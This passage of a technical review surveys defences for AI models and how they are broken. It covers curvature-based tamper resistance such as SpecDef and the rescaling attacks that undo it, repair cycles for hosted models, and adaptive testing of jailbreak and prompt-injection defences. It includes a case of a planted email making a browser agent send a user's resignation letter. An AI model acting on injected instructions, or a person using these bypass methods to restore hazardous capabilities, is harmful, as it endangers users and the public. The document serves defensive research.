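The attacker wants to reach θ\*, and *h* is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes as θ moves. With a learning rate η, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − η*h*, so after *t* steps

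$$\theta_t-\theta^*=(1-\eta h)^t\,(\theta_0-\theta^*)$$

Cutting the distance a hundredfold takes 459 steps if η*h* is 0.01 and 44 if it is 0.1. Because the loss depends on the square of the distance, cutting the loss a hundredfold takes about half as many steps, 230 and 22 respectively.

The same function can look resistant or weak depending on the learning rate and how its parameters are scaled. An attacker can cut the number of steps from 459 to 44 by raising the learning rate tenfold. Rescaling the parameters has the same effect. If the attacker replaces θ with 3.16φ and trains φ, the model's outputs stay the same, but a change in φ has 3.16 times the effect and the slope is 3.16 times as steep, so the curvature is about ten times as high. A developer could do the reverse and publish a model that seems ten times as resistant if the attacker doesn't change the learning rate.

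With a single parameter, the attacker could set η*h* to 1 and finish in one step. Models are harder to train because their curvature differs from one direction to another. If η*h* exceeds 2 in any direction, each step overshoots the minimum and ends farther from it than it began, so training diverges. Suppose the curvature is 10,000 in one direction and 1 in another. The learning rate must then stay below 0.0002 to avoid diverging in the steep direction. At a rate of 0.0001, cutting the distance to the minimum a hundredfold along the flat direction takes about 46,000 steps. The ratio of the highest curvature to the lowest, here 10,000, is called the condition number.

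### The same defence at different learning rates

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, an overlapping group (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the learning rate matters in practice. They fine-tuned defended models on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and counted the steps until the model answered more than 60% of a separate set of questions correctly. They stopped each run after at most 510 steps. The table shows averages over three runs. ELM, like RMU, is an unlearning method, and RepNoise scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful text.

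| Model | Lowest learning rate | 5 times higher | 10 times higher | 30 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no defence | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | over 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* | no figure | no figure | over 510 | 126 |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR prevented almost all relearning over 510 steps, with the model's score rising only from 29.0% to 30.7%. At ten times that rate, the model passed 60% in about 66 steps. The undefended model took 20, so TAR added about 46. Since attackers can try several learning rates, only the smallest number in each row is a fair estimate of the defence. The filtered model's 126 steps are not directly comparable with the Llama models' results because its architecture and training history are different.

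The 60% mark may overstate how much dangerous knowledge came back. The undefended model, which started at 48.2%, also passed 60% within ten steps at the highest rate. Ten steps is very little training, so part of the gain probably came from the model getting used to this kind of question.

### SpecDef: raising curvature without changing the outputs

Rosati and colleagues considered three ways to slow an attacker's training. A developer could trap the model in a bad local minimum, where every small change increases the loss on the harmful task, but such minima are rare in large networks and hard to find. The developer could also move the weights far from any harmful solution, but a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks. The remaining option is to raise the curvature of the loss on the harmful task.

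Their method, SpecDef (spectral deformation), does this without retraining. Take a layer that multiplies its input by 2. SpecDef replaces it with a layer that multiplies by 20,000, followed by a new one that multiplies by 0.0001. The output is the same, but the model is now extremely sensitive to small weight changes. If training moves the new layer's number from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the output doubles. Fine-tuning at ordinary learning rates therefore wrecks the model, and at rates low enough to avoid this, the updates are too small to teach it anything.

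A weight matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches its input in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a constant and inserts layers that cancel the change. Rosati and colleagues prove that enlarging these values raises a lower bound on the model's highest curvature, although the bound can be weak if the matrices around the layer are poorly aligned with it.

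With a multiplier of 10,000, a Llama model already unlearned with ELM doubled in perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, within 20 steps at all five learning rates tested. Rosati and colleagues call this collapse and count it as a successful defence because the attacker wants a working model. Before any attack, SpecDef changed scores on general tests by at most one percentage point, even with a multiplier of a billion. Three optimizers that adapt to curvature, Sophia, Muon and AdaHessian, did not get around SpecDef once the multiplier was large enough.

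SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so a law firm that wants the model to write better contracts would have as much trouble training it as an attacker does. Small multipliers can speed up training, because larger gradients help until they cause divergence. Rosati and colleagues used this against earlier defences. RMU and RepNoise models that had resisted training for 510 steps passed 60% in about 25 steps after a mild deformation that left their outputs unchanged.

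### The limit theorem

An attacker who knows what SpecDef does can apply the same idea in reverse. Let *M* be the largest singular value in a network with *n* layers. Rosati and colleagues prove that by adding at most (*k* − 1)*n* layers, the attacker can reduce the largest value to

$$M^{1/k}$$

and still keep the outputs the same. A layer that stretches its input a million times can become two layers that each stretch it a thousand times, or six that each stretch it ten times. The size of the model grows in proportion to *k*. If the developer squares *M*, the attacker only has to double *k* to get back to the same value.

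A companion theorem extends this result beyond SpecDef. It assumes that inputs are bounded and that the parts of the network other than its weight matrices cannot amplify a signal much, which is roughly true of standard designs. Then a developer can raise curvature without limit only through the weight matrices, so the attack works against every defence that does this while preserving the outputs. The theorem does not cover removing facts from the training data, or methods such as SEAM that aim to make the tampered model useless.

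Test results were consistent with the theorem. When SpecDef had deformed one layer of a Llama model with a multiplier of a billion, adding three layers restored training, and the model passed 60% in 30 steps. Undoing the defence took more resources when SpecDef had deformed every layer of a 360-million-parameter model. The attacker then needed about 4 to 10 times as many parameters, depending on the multiplier. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

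Many home computers could handle that. If the same ratio held for a 20-billion-parameter model, the attacker would need to train at least 200 billion parameters, which takes a server and some skill. But there may be a way that needs less compute, since Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could merge SpecDef's inserted layers with their neighbours.

They conclude that controlling training speed cannot secure a model against determined attackers. They recommend it mainly for preventing accidents, such as a company removing a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for another purpose. But in its present form, SpecDef prevents such accidents only by blocking the fine-tuning itself.

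### Steep curvature does not always mean slow training

The argument that high curvature slows training also has a gap. The classical formulas give a number of steps that is always enough to reach the goal, so a large number does not prove that the attacker needs that many. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to defences that rely on a high condition number.

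In the example with curvatures of 10,000 and 1, suppose the learning rate is 0.0001. Reaching a harmful solution some distance away along the flat direction takes tens of thousands of steps. Reaching one along the steep direction takes a single step, because 1 − 0.0001 × 10,000 is zero. The condition number is the same in both cases, but for the same distance, the starting gradient is 10,000 times larger in the steep direction.

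Nguyen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the attacker's remaining loss after *t* steps of gradient descent. The bound is a term that shrinks slowly when the condition number is high, minus a sum that grows with the squared size of the gradient at each step. It is useful to a defender only if the condition number is high and the gradients stay small. A developer would therefore want to find a plateau, where the harmful loss is high but almost flat.

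The BECON training method penalizes how much one small training step on harmful data would lower the loss on that data, much as Booster does. It also raises the condition number. The method needs both parts. If the loss were flat in every direction, the attacker could take bigger steps, but a steep direction makes training diverge when the steps are big.

This is still not a certificate for a language model. The proof assumes that the loss is shaped like a single bowl, but neural network losses are not. The bound also depends on the gradients at every step of the attack, whereas BECON flattens the loss only near the released weights. An attacker can also change both the gradients and the curvature by rescaling the weights.

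### Why missing information is not a guarantee

In their later paper, Rosati and colleagues test mathematically whether a model with no trace of a subject must be slow to learn it. If so, a developer could perhaps rely on the model's ignorance and ignore curvature. The researchers use mutual information, which measures how far one thing can be predicted from another and is zero when the two are independent. For filtering, they measure it between the removed documents and the trained weights, and for unlearning, between the correct answers and the model's internal representation of the questions.

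If a guaranteed minimum number of training steps is calculated from mutual information alone, it must be the same for every model with the same mutual information. An attacker can multiply some weights by a constant and divide others to compensate, which leaves the outputs and the mutual information unchanged but can make training much faster. The guaranteed minimum therefore can't be higher than the number of steps the fastest of these equivalent versions needs.

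Even the fastest version might still be slow when the information is zero. Rosati and colleagues rule this out with a model that has one parameter, *a*. The input *X* is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is *X* itself, and the model outputs *aX*. The developer releases it with *a* = 0, so it outputs 0 for every question and reveals nothing about the answer. The attacker's loss is

$$L(a)=\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

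Its slope at *a* = 0 is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 moves *a* to 1, where every answer is correct. The example also fits complete filtering if the harmless training data affect only a separate part of the model. Zero information alone therefore cannot guarantee that relearning takes more than one step.

Relearning is this fast because the answer is already in the input and the model only has to pass it on. A small change to the design can prevent relearning by gradient descent. If the model outputs *abX*, it can be released in two ways that both contain no information about the answer. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, it again recovers in one step. With both parameters at 0, the gradient is zero, so gradient descent never changes them and the model never recovers.

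Experiments on small language models show the same dependence on scaling. In one, researchers froze a model and added a final part that initially gave the same output for every input. When they trained only this part, the model could usually sort news articles with at least 70% accuracy after one step. When they made the signal entering this part 50 times weaker, the starting outputs did not change, but reaching that accuracy took 306 steps. A learning rate 2,500 times higher would cancel the difference exactly, as in the quadratic example.

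Another experiment removed a very small model's ability to tell world news from business news. Rescaling the model's weights cut recovery from 280 steps to 25, though this comparison was run only once. A copy that had never learned the distinction needed about 75 steps, fewer than the scrubbed model's average of 252, apparently because general language training had prepared it well. This is little evidence about how quickly a model would learn obscure virology facts, which it cannot work out from ordinary English.

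### The rerun of Deep Ignorance

Rosati and colleagues then applied the argument to the filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained for *Deep Ignorance*. They fine-tuned both on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, with and without a rescaling that leaves the outputs unchanged. The table gives average accuracy at the end of training and the median number of steps to reach 60% on the training questions.

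| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions | Steps to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Without rescaling, filtering seems to protect the model. After rescaling, the filtered model nearly matched the unfiltered one on the training questions, 69.3% against 68.9%. The last row shows that rescaling can also make an unfiltered model look more resistant than a filtered one. So a difference in recovery speed between two models does not prove that missing knowledge caused it.

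Rosati and colleagues go further and call the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* an artifact of how the weights represent the model. Their data do not establish this, because rescaling only narrowed the gap from 14.7 percentage points to 6.0 on held-out questions, which test more than memory of the training answers. With three runs per model and 100 held-out questions, the remaining gap could be noise or a real effect of filtering.

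The comparison is also uneven because Rosati and colleagues sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one, which might have improved as well. By their own principle, a fair test would compare both models at the fastest scaling an attacker can find.

All the runs used plain stochastic gradient descent and stopped after 293 steps. O'Brien and colleagues ran much longer attacks, so the rerun does not repeat their main test. Rosati and colleagues note that the effect of rescaling under other optimizers needs separate analysis. Their February paper does offer some support from a different attack. At a learning rate where the filtered model had stalled for 510 steps, they got it past 60% in about 200 steps by averaging each step over more examples.

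Recovery time also leaves out what may be the main advantage of filtering, that the attacker has to find the missing facts, because it counts only the steps needed once the attacker has the training data.

### What a certificate would have to limit

Certifying that relearning will be slow requires a limit on how much progress an attacker can make at every step, for every rescaling the attacker could use. Measurements of the released weights alone do not give this limit, because the curvature and gradients change as the attacker trains. For some models, Rosati and colleagues can instead prove that an attack will succeed within a certain number of steps.

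Several of the same researchers have tried to raise curvature only for a chosen kind of data, which, unlike SpecDef, could leave harmless fine-tuning possible. They published a paper on this distribution-specific control in July 2026, and later described such guarantees as holding under specified assumptions about the attack. An attacker who has the weights can break those assumptions.

Rosati and colleagues also suggest looking at methods other than training, such as hardware that checks what software it is running, or encryption that lets people use a model without reading its weights. Either could support stronger guarantees, but a model that people cannot freely read and change is no longer open-weight in the usual sense.

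## Updating defences after deployment

The developer of a hosted model does not need proof that its defence will hold, because it can change the model after an attack succeeds. Safety then depends on how quickly the developer finds and blocks each new attack, and on whether the fix weakens something else.

### The repair cycle

Suppose a company hosts an assistant that manages its users' email and calendars, and somebody finds a new way to hide instructions in meeting invitations. A repair goes roughly like this:

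1. The company notices the attack through user reports, automatic monitoring or its own testers. An attack that leaves no visible trace may go on for months.
2. Staff confirm it by reproducing it on the current version. They may dismiss a real attack because it works only one time in fifty.
3. They generate variants by rewording the instructions, translating them and moving them into other kinds of file. If the variants are too similar, the defence will learn to recognize one text and miss the method behind it.
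4. They retrain a filter or the model itself. A filter is usually quicker to change, but the model stays vulnerable to anything that gets past it. Either can lose its resistance to older attacks.
5. They test the update on old attacks, on variants kept out of training and on ordinary work. A filter that has learned to distrust invitations in general will block real meetings.
6. They release the update in stages and keep the previous version ready in case something breaks. Until the release is complete, the attack still works on some users.
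7. They go back to watching. A fall in detected attacks may mean that the attackers have given up, or that they have found a version the monitoring misses.

False alarms can overwhelm the staff in step 2. *Adaptive active-defense hardening of ML-based NIDS against RL-driven adversaries* (Ioannou, Christophorou and colleagues, May 2026) gives an example from network security. A detector that wrongly flags 4% of harmless traffic would raise 40,000 false alerts on a network with a million harmless connections a day. Even at 0.1%, staff would have 1,000 a day to check.

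Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* that attacks collected from live use are also difficult to train on, because they come without correct answers and there may be only a few of them. An attacker who knows that the developer trains on live inputs can also send misleading ones to damage the next version (poisoning).

### Time to repair and exposure

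Dai and colleagues wrote about image classifiers, though they mention jailbreaks as another use for their ideas. They argue that no single model is likely to withstand every attack that people will ever invent, so researchers should also judge a defence by how fast it recovers. They call a defence resilient if it meets four conditions:

- Its error on ordinary inputs never exceeds a limit δ_c.
- Its error on attacks it has already met stays below δ_k.
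- Its error on a new attack stays below a looser limit, δ_u, from the start.
- Within a time Δt of the new attack's appearance, an updated model brings that error below δ_k as well.

*Continual adaptive robustness* is a simpler version of this problem. The developer learns how the new attack works, for example from a published paper, and can then generate as many labelled examples as it needs. This avoids having to rely on scarce, unlabelled or poisoned data. However, Δt is measured here from when the developer learns of the attack. Until then, the defence only has to stay within the looser limit, however long the attack goes unnoticed.

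It therefore helps to measure two periods. *Time to repair* runs from the moment the developer learns of an attack until the fix reaches every user. *Exposure* starts earlier, when attackers first use the method, and ends at the same point. If the number of attempts and their success rate stay constant, then

$$\text{successful attacks}=\text{attempts per day}\times\text{success rate}\times\text{days of exposure}$$

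Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a day and 20% succeed. The company notices after ten days and needs four more to release a fix, so 2,800 attacks succeed. Halving the time to repair would prevent 400 of them, and halving the time to notice would prevent 1,000. Halving the success rate to 10%, by making the model more robust to unfamiliar attacks from the start, would prevent 1,400. Attempts often increase as news of a method spreads, in which case the most attacks succeed in the last days before the fix.

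### How updates erase older protection

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, measured how training against new attacks one at a time affects protection against earlier ones. They first trained a classifier on CIFAR10 photographs to withstand small changes in pixel values, and it classified 69.7% of images correctly under that attack. After they fine-tuned it on a new attack that slightly bends the image, its accuracy under the first attack fell to 45.5%.

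The next update did more damage. Training on a third attack cut accuracy under the bending attack from 54.5% to 11.2%, and training on a fourth cut it to 3.9%. A company that trained only on the latest attack would therefore keep losing its protection against earlier attacks, which attackers could then reuse.

The obvious remedy is to mix old attacks into every update. Dai and colleagues also add a penalty to the training loss:

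$$L_{\text{attack}}(\theta)+\lambda\cdot\text{average of}\ \max_{x'}\lVert h_\theta(x')-h_\theta(x)\rVert$$

Here *h* gives the model's raw score for each possible label, *x* is a clean image and *x*′ is an attacked version of it. The penalty grows with how far an attack can move the scores. The paper proves that the difference between a model's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the scores, plus a sampling error. If neither attack can move the scores far, a model that withstands one should do nearly as well against the other.

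The table shows the results after all four attacks. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every one of them.

| Training method | Correct under all four attacks | Hours for the last update |
|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 2.5% | 3.11 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 19.2% | 4.24 |
| Mix of old and new attacks | 29.4% | 2.34 |
| Mix of old and new attacks, with penalty | 34.9% | 3.35 |
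| Most damaging known attack for each image | 36.0% | 8.45 |
| Full retraining on all four attacks | 37.4% | 61.09 |

The mix with the penalty came within 2.5 percentage points of full retraining, and its last update took about an eighteenth of the time. A service under attack would get a fix the same day instead of two and a half days later. But full retraining gave better results than updating on the other two sets of images that Dai and colleagues tested. Even the best model in the table failed on more than 60% of the images.

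The penalty also helped before any update. When Dai and colleagues used it in the original training, accuracy under the bending attack was 48.2% before the model had seen any examples of that attack, compared with 2.1% without the penalty. This limits the damage while a new attack is still unknown. However, the original training took twice as long, and accuracy on clean images fell from 91.2% to 89.4%.

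### Defences that learn to respond during an attack

Between updates, a developer can use an active defence, which changes how the system responds during an attack. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train both such a defence and the attacks against it.

In this game, the attacker wants a classifier to give an image a particular wrong label. The attacker sees only the label the system returns. It starts from a picture that already has the wanted label and moves it step by step towards the original image, checking that the label stays wrong. It wins if the final picture is close enough to the original after at most 5,000 queries.

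An attack of this kind relies on the system returning its best guess. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that to stop it reliably, the system must sometimes return a different answer, and must use a record of earlier queries to decide when.

Their defence converts each query into a point in a space where similar images lie close together. It stores the last query it classified as hostile and draws a sphere around that point. If a new query falls inside the sphere, the system returns the second most likely label. The defence learns how large to make the sphere. A larger sphere catches more of the attack but also gives wrong answers to a larger number of innocent users. Unlike Blacklight, the defence does not reject queries, so attackers cannot learn from rejections.

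The attacker learns to set its controls, such as step length. In later rounds it can also alter its queries, for example by rotating them, so that they look less alike. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested two existing attacks, HSJA and BAGS, and let the two sides adapt in turn. The table gives the share of 100 CIFAR10 test cases in which the attacker won.

| Situation | HSJA | BAGS |
|---|---|---|
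| Original attack, no active defence | 100% | 5% |
| Original attack, fixed active defence | 7% | 0% |
| Attack learns to beat the fixed defence | 85% | 93% |
| Defence learns to stop the original attack | 0% | 0% |
| Attack learns to beat the trained defence | 2% | 30% |
| Defence learns to stop the trained attack | 0% | 0% |

The fixed defence appeared to work very well until the attack adapted to it. The BAGS attack appeared harmless in its original form but became more successful than HSJA once it could learn. Ordinary adversarial training of the classifier could not replace an active defence, since HSJA still succeeded every time against a model trained this way.

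The side that adapted last did better each time, but the attackers gained much less from their second round of learning than from their first. When both sides learned at once, the HSJA attack succeeded 23% of the time in the attacker's best run and 1% in the defender's. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues take the shrinking swings as a sign that the contest settles down. That is plausible for a fixed set of controls, but a few rounds on small images are weak evidence, and a real attacker can switch to a different method.

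They also tested such a switch. A version of OARS based on HSJA succeeded 50% of the time against the trained defence, the same rate as against Blacklight. After the defence trained against OARS, the success rate fell to 5%. On handwritten digits, the defence stopped OARS without further training. A learned defence can therefore reduce the number of repairs a developer has to make, but some new attacks will still require one.

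In these CIFAR10 tests, the active defence lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than half a percentage point. It would be harder to use in a chatbot, where a deliberately wrong answer to an innocent question could do harm.

### A full repair loop in network security

Ioannou and colleagues automated most of the repair cycle for a system that detects hostile network traffic. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning alters hostile traffic until the detector classifies it as harmless. The defender collects the successful attacks and retrains the detector on them, together with the original data and a sample of harmless traffic to guard against forgetting. The retrained detector replaces the old one only if it detects more attacks without raising too many false alarms.

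The headline result is that the retrained detector scored perfectly on the original test data, as the best detectors had before the attack. This shows that retraining did no harm to ordinary detection, but not that the repaired detector can stop an attacker who adapts to it.

Ioannou and colleagues tested that in only one configuration, by training a new attacker from scratch against the repaired detector. The new attacker needed 1,200 practice episodes, compared with 500 for the first. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.31 under the new attack, up from zero under the first. If nearly all its alarms were correct, it caught about 18% of the new attacks.

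The loop also has a long built-in delay. In the experiments, retraining started after 20,000 successful attacks. That delay may be tolerable for a network scan, but not for an assistant that can send money or delete files.

The choice of training examples was another weakness. An optional filter picks out attacks for retraining, but two of the four filters caught only about 60% of the attacks from the most sophisticated attacker. With either of them, the repaired detector's F1 score was 0.20 lower than with no filter. Ioannou and colleagues call this "poisoning by omission", because the detector never learned from the attacks that the filter missed. But both filters lowered the score by exactly the same amount, so something else may have contributed.

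### Repairs to deployed language models

Developers of language models have tried to shorten the cycle by learning more from each attack. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues had a language model write many variants of a known jailbreak and then trained an input filter on them. With only one example of each jailbreak strategy to work from, this method cut the success rate more than 240-fold for jailbreaks like those the filter had seen and more than 15-fold for a less familiar set. The tests used fixed collections of jailbreaks, so they give little evidence of how well the filter would stop attackers who study it after an update.

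The method is now part of ordinary practice. When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it would generate synthetic jailbreaks similar to those it discovered and use them to train new classifiers.

Anthropic's classifiers also show how a defence changes from one version to the next. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes separate filters for the user's messages and the model's replies. The developers train both on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, so they can respond to a new threat by editing the list and generating more examples. This version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a public challenge in February 2025, four participants got past it on all eight levels.

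Its successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), judges each reply together with the conversation that led to it, because a reply can look harmless on its own. A filter that needs little compute checks all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a second filter that needs more. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic fell to 0.05%. Reducing compute and refusals matters almost as much as catching more attacks when a defence has to run on every conversation, since a company may switch off a filter that annoys its customers.

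Google and OpenAI have also tried to find attacks before outsiders use them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), by Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a set of adaptive attacks that the team runs continuously against old, current and future versions of Gemini. The team uses the results in training, and found that defences that worked against fixed attacks often did much worse against adaptive ones.

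In December 2025, OpenAI described a similar loop for the agent in its Atlas browser. An attacker model trained with reinforcement learning had found a new class of prompt injections. In one example, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI released a newly trained model and strengthened the safeguards around it. GPT-Red later served as the attacker for successive models.

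If the developer finds an attack before outsiders do, it can repair the model before users are exposed. But the developer's own attacker may try different attacks from those outsiders try, so the developer still has to monitor live use for attacks. The figures above cover success rates, refusals and costs, but not exposure, which matters most to a user whose assistant is vulnerable today.

### What remains possible after publishing weights

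Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot monitor downloaded copies for attacks or replace them. It can still confirm an attack that somebody reports and publish a retrained version, but each user decides whether to install it.

How much an update helps depends on who the attacker is. Users at risk of prompt injection have good reason to install it, but someone who wants help with a weapon will keep the old version, or go back to it if the new one refuses. An open-weight developer can therefore reduce its users' exposure to prompt injection, but can do very little about deliberate misuse of a model it has already published.

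Companies that host open-weight models for others can see the traffic, add filters and replace the model for all their customers at once. The original developer can help by telling them about new attacks and publishing updated filters. These measures protect the people who use those services, but attackers can avoid them by running the model themselves.

A developer can also host a model for some months before publishing the weights, and fix the weaknesses attackers find in that time. The developer learns from real attacks made through the model's inputs, but learns much less about tampering, because nobody outside the company can change the weights until they are released. Hardening the model after publication may not help, since defences such as Fool's Gold fail if an attacker has an earlier, unprotected copy.

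## Running a test in which the attacker adapts

Developers need to find a defence's weaknesses before attackers do, especially if they publish the model, because they cannot repair it afterwards. The usual test compares the success rate of a fixed set of attacks with and without the defence. This measures resistance to those attacks, but it poorly predicts what happens when an attacker keeps trying.

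### Why static tests mislead

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) compares static and adaptive tests on two small open-weight models, using 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. In the static test, the attacker sent one fixed prompt for each request. In the adaptive test, another language model wrote the prompts, read the replies and had up to ten attempts.

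The table shows the percentage of requests on which the attacker succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B. The self-reminder adds a safety note after the user's message. The layered defence combines such a note with spotlighting and has the model reread each reply for harm before releasing it.

| Defence | Static, one attempt | Adaptive, up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% |
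| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% |

The layered defence failed on fewer than one request in ten in the static test, but on almost half against the adaptive attacker. On the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, the static test also ranked two of the defences in the wrong order, so a developer who relied on it could have chosen the weaker one.

Most of the rise on Qwen came from repeated attempts, even without feedback. In a sample of 100 requests, an attacker that never saw the replies succeeded on 70 with no defence and on 41 against the layered defence. The attacker was a small model that did not know which defence it faced, so a better-informed one might succeed more often than the table shows.

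A defence can also do well on a static test by memorizing known attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that many developers use known attacks to design or train a defence and then test it on similar ones. They found that defences with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

### What researchers learned from image classifiers

Researchers had run into the same problem years earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers, all from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of each defence claimed it would withstand an attacker with full access to the model.

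Seven of them relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. A gradient attack follows the slope of the loss towards images that the classifier misreads. If a defence rounds off the pixel values or adds randomness, the slope may vanish or point the wrong way. The attack then stalls, even though misread images still exist nearby. Athalye and colleagues estimated the missing slopes in other ways, and defeated six of these defences completely and the seventh partly.

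One of the six defenses converted each pixel into a coarse code, and its developers also trained the classifier against attacks. They reported 80% accuracy under attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30%. A classifier trained against attacks without the code kept about 50% accuracy. The code had weakened the attacks used in training, so the classifier learned to resist only weak ones.

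Adaptive testing then became normal, but it was often done badly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) studied thirteen newer defences, nearly all of which had gone through some kind of adaptive test, and got around every one using only existing tools. A common mistake in the earlier tests was to reuse an attack that had beaten an older defence without adapting it to the new one.

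No single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people would always have to adapt attacks by hand. That conclusion now looks too strong, since Nasr and colleagues later used the same automated search against eight defences for language models. The search still used feedback from each defence it attacked, however.

The image problem remains unsolved. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up in adaptive tests, but it does not carry over to other threat models and it lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

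### Twelve defences for language models

Many researchers went back to static tests when they moved on to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues retested twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

The researchers tested the defences with a gradient attack, an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning, an automated search and human competitors. The competition had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. The table gives the highest success rate of an automated attack.

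| How the defence works | Defence | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% each |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% each |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on a hidden check | MELON | 95% |
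| | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

Three of these defences have static results on the same benchmark, AgentDojo. Its ready-made attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. A developer looking at those figures would have thought the problem was almost solved.

The table's figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each one on the benchmark from its original paper. The figures also understate what people can do. When the researchers compared the two on a subset of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time. The competition had over 500 participants, who together had far more ideas to try than any single attacker would.

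Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. They also stress that no test can prove a defence robust. At best, a test shows that capable testers tried hard to break the defence and failed.

### The procedure

These results suggest an order for the work, in which each step prevents a particular mistake:

1. Fix the threat model and stop changing the defence. Otherwise, the developer can dismiss a successful attack afterwards as out of scope, or test a different version from the one it releases. Calling the attacker "adaptive" is not specific enough. As *PIPETTE* (2026) points out, machine-learning researchers use the word for attackers who know the defence, and security researchers use it for attackers who improve by querying the target. Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker could query the target but did not know the defence.
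2. Tell the testers how the defence works. If they don't know, the test partly measures how well the developer keeps a secret. MELON, for example, runs an agent a second time with a hidden dummy request and checks whether it takes the same actions. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing this and 95% of the time when it did.
3. Set a budget that is large enough, and use the same one for every defence. A defence can look strong only because the testers stopped early. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. *AttriGuard* (2026) gives its attacker 200 full runs for each test case. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026)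 gives competing attacks of the same type equal numbers of queries, so that none wins just by having more.
4. Tune the attack to this defence. A borrowed attack may fail because of a detail that a real attacker would soon fix. Athalye and colleagues list several signs of poor tuning. An attacker without access to the weights may do better than one with access, random guessing may find successes that the attack missed, or allowing larger changes to the input may not raise the success rate. Tramèr and colleagues add that the score the attack tries to improve has to track real success.
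5. Verify the successes. Automatic graders are models too, and an attack can learn to fool the grader instead of the defence, which makes the defence look worse than it is. The attack can also drift towards a harmless version of the request. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their attacks by hand. In *Verifying Intent and Harm* (2026), an independent language model checked that each rewritten prompt kept its harmful aim, and two people audited 1,000 of the prompts.
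6. Measure utility, because a defence that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Bayoumi and colleagues' layered defence raised refusals of harmless requests from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama, using prompts written to look suspicious. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tests utility first and drops the defences that lose too much. For agents, *PIPETTE* also measures how often they finish the user's task while under attack.
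7. Repeat the test with independent testers and held-out scenarios. Developers tend to test the attacks they had in mind when they designed the defence. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tried well-known methods that nobody had systematically tested on hardened models. Success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Held-out scenarios show whether the defence works beyond the cases its developer used to adjust it.

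If the developer changes the defence in response to the findings, the old results no longer apply and the testers have to attack the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to a machine-learning test set, which researchers keep aside until they have finished building the model.

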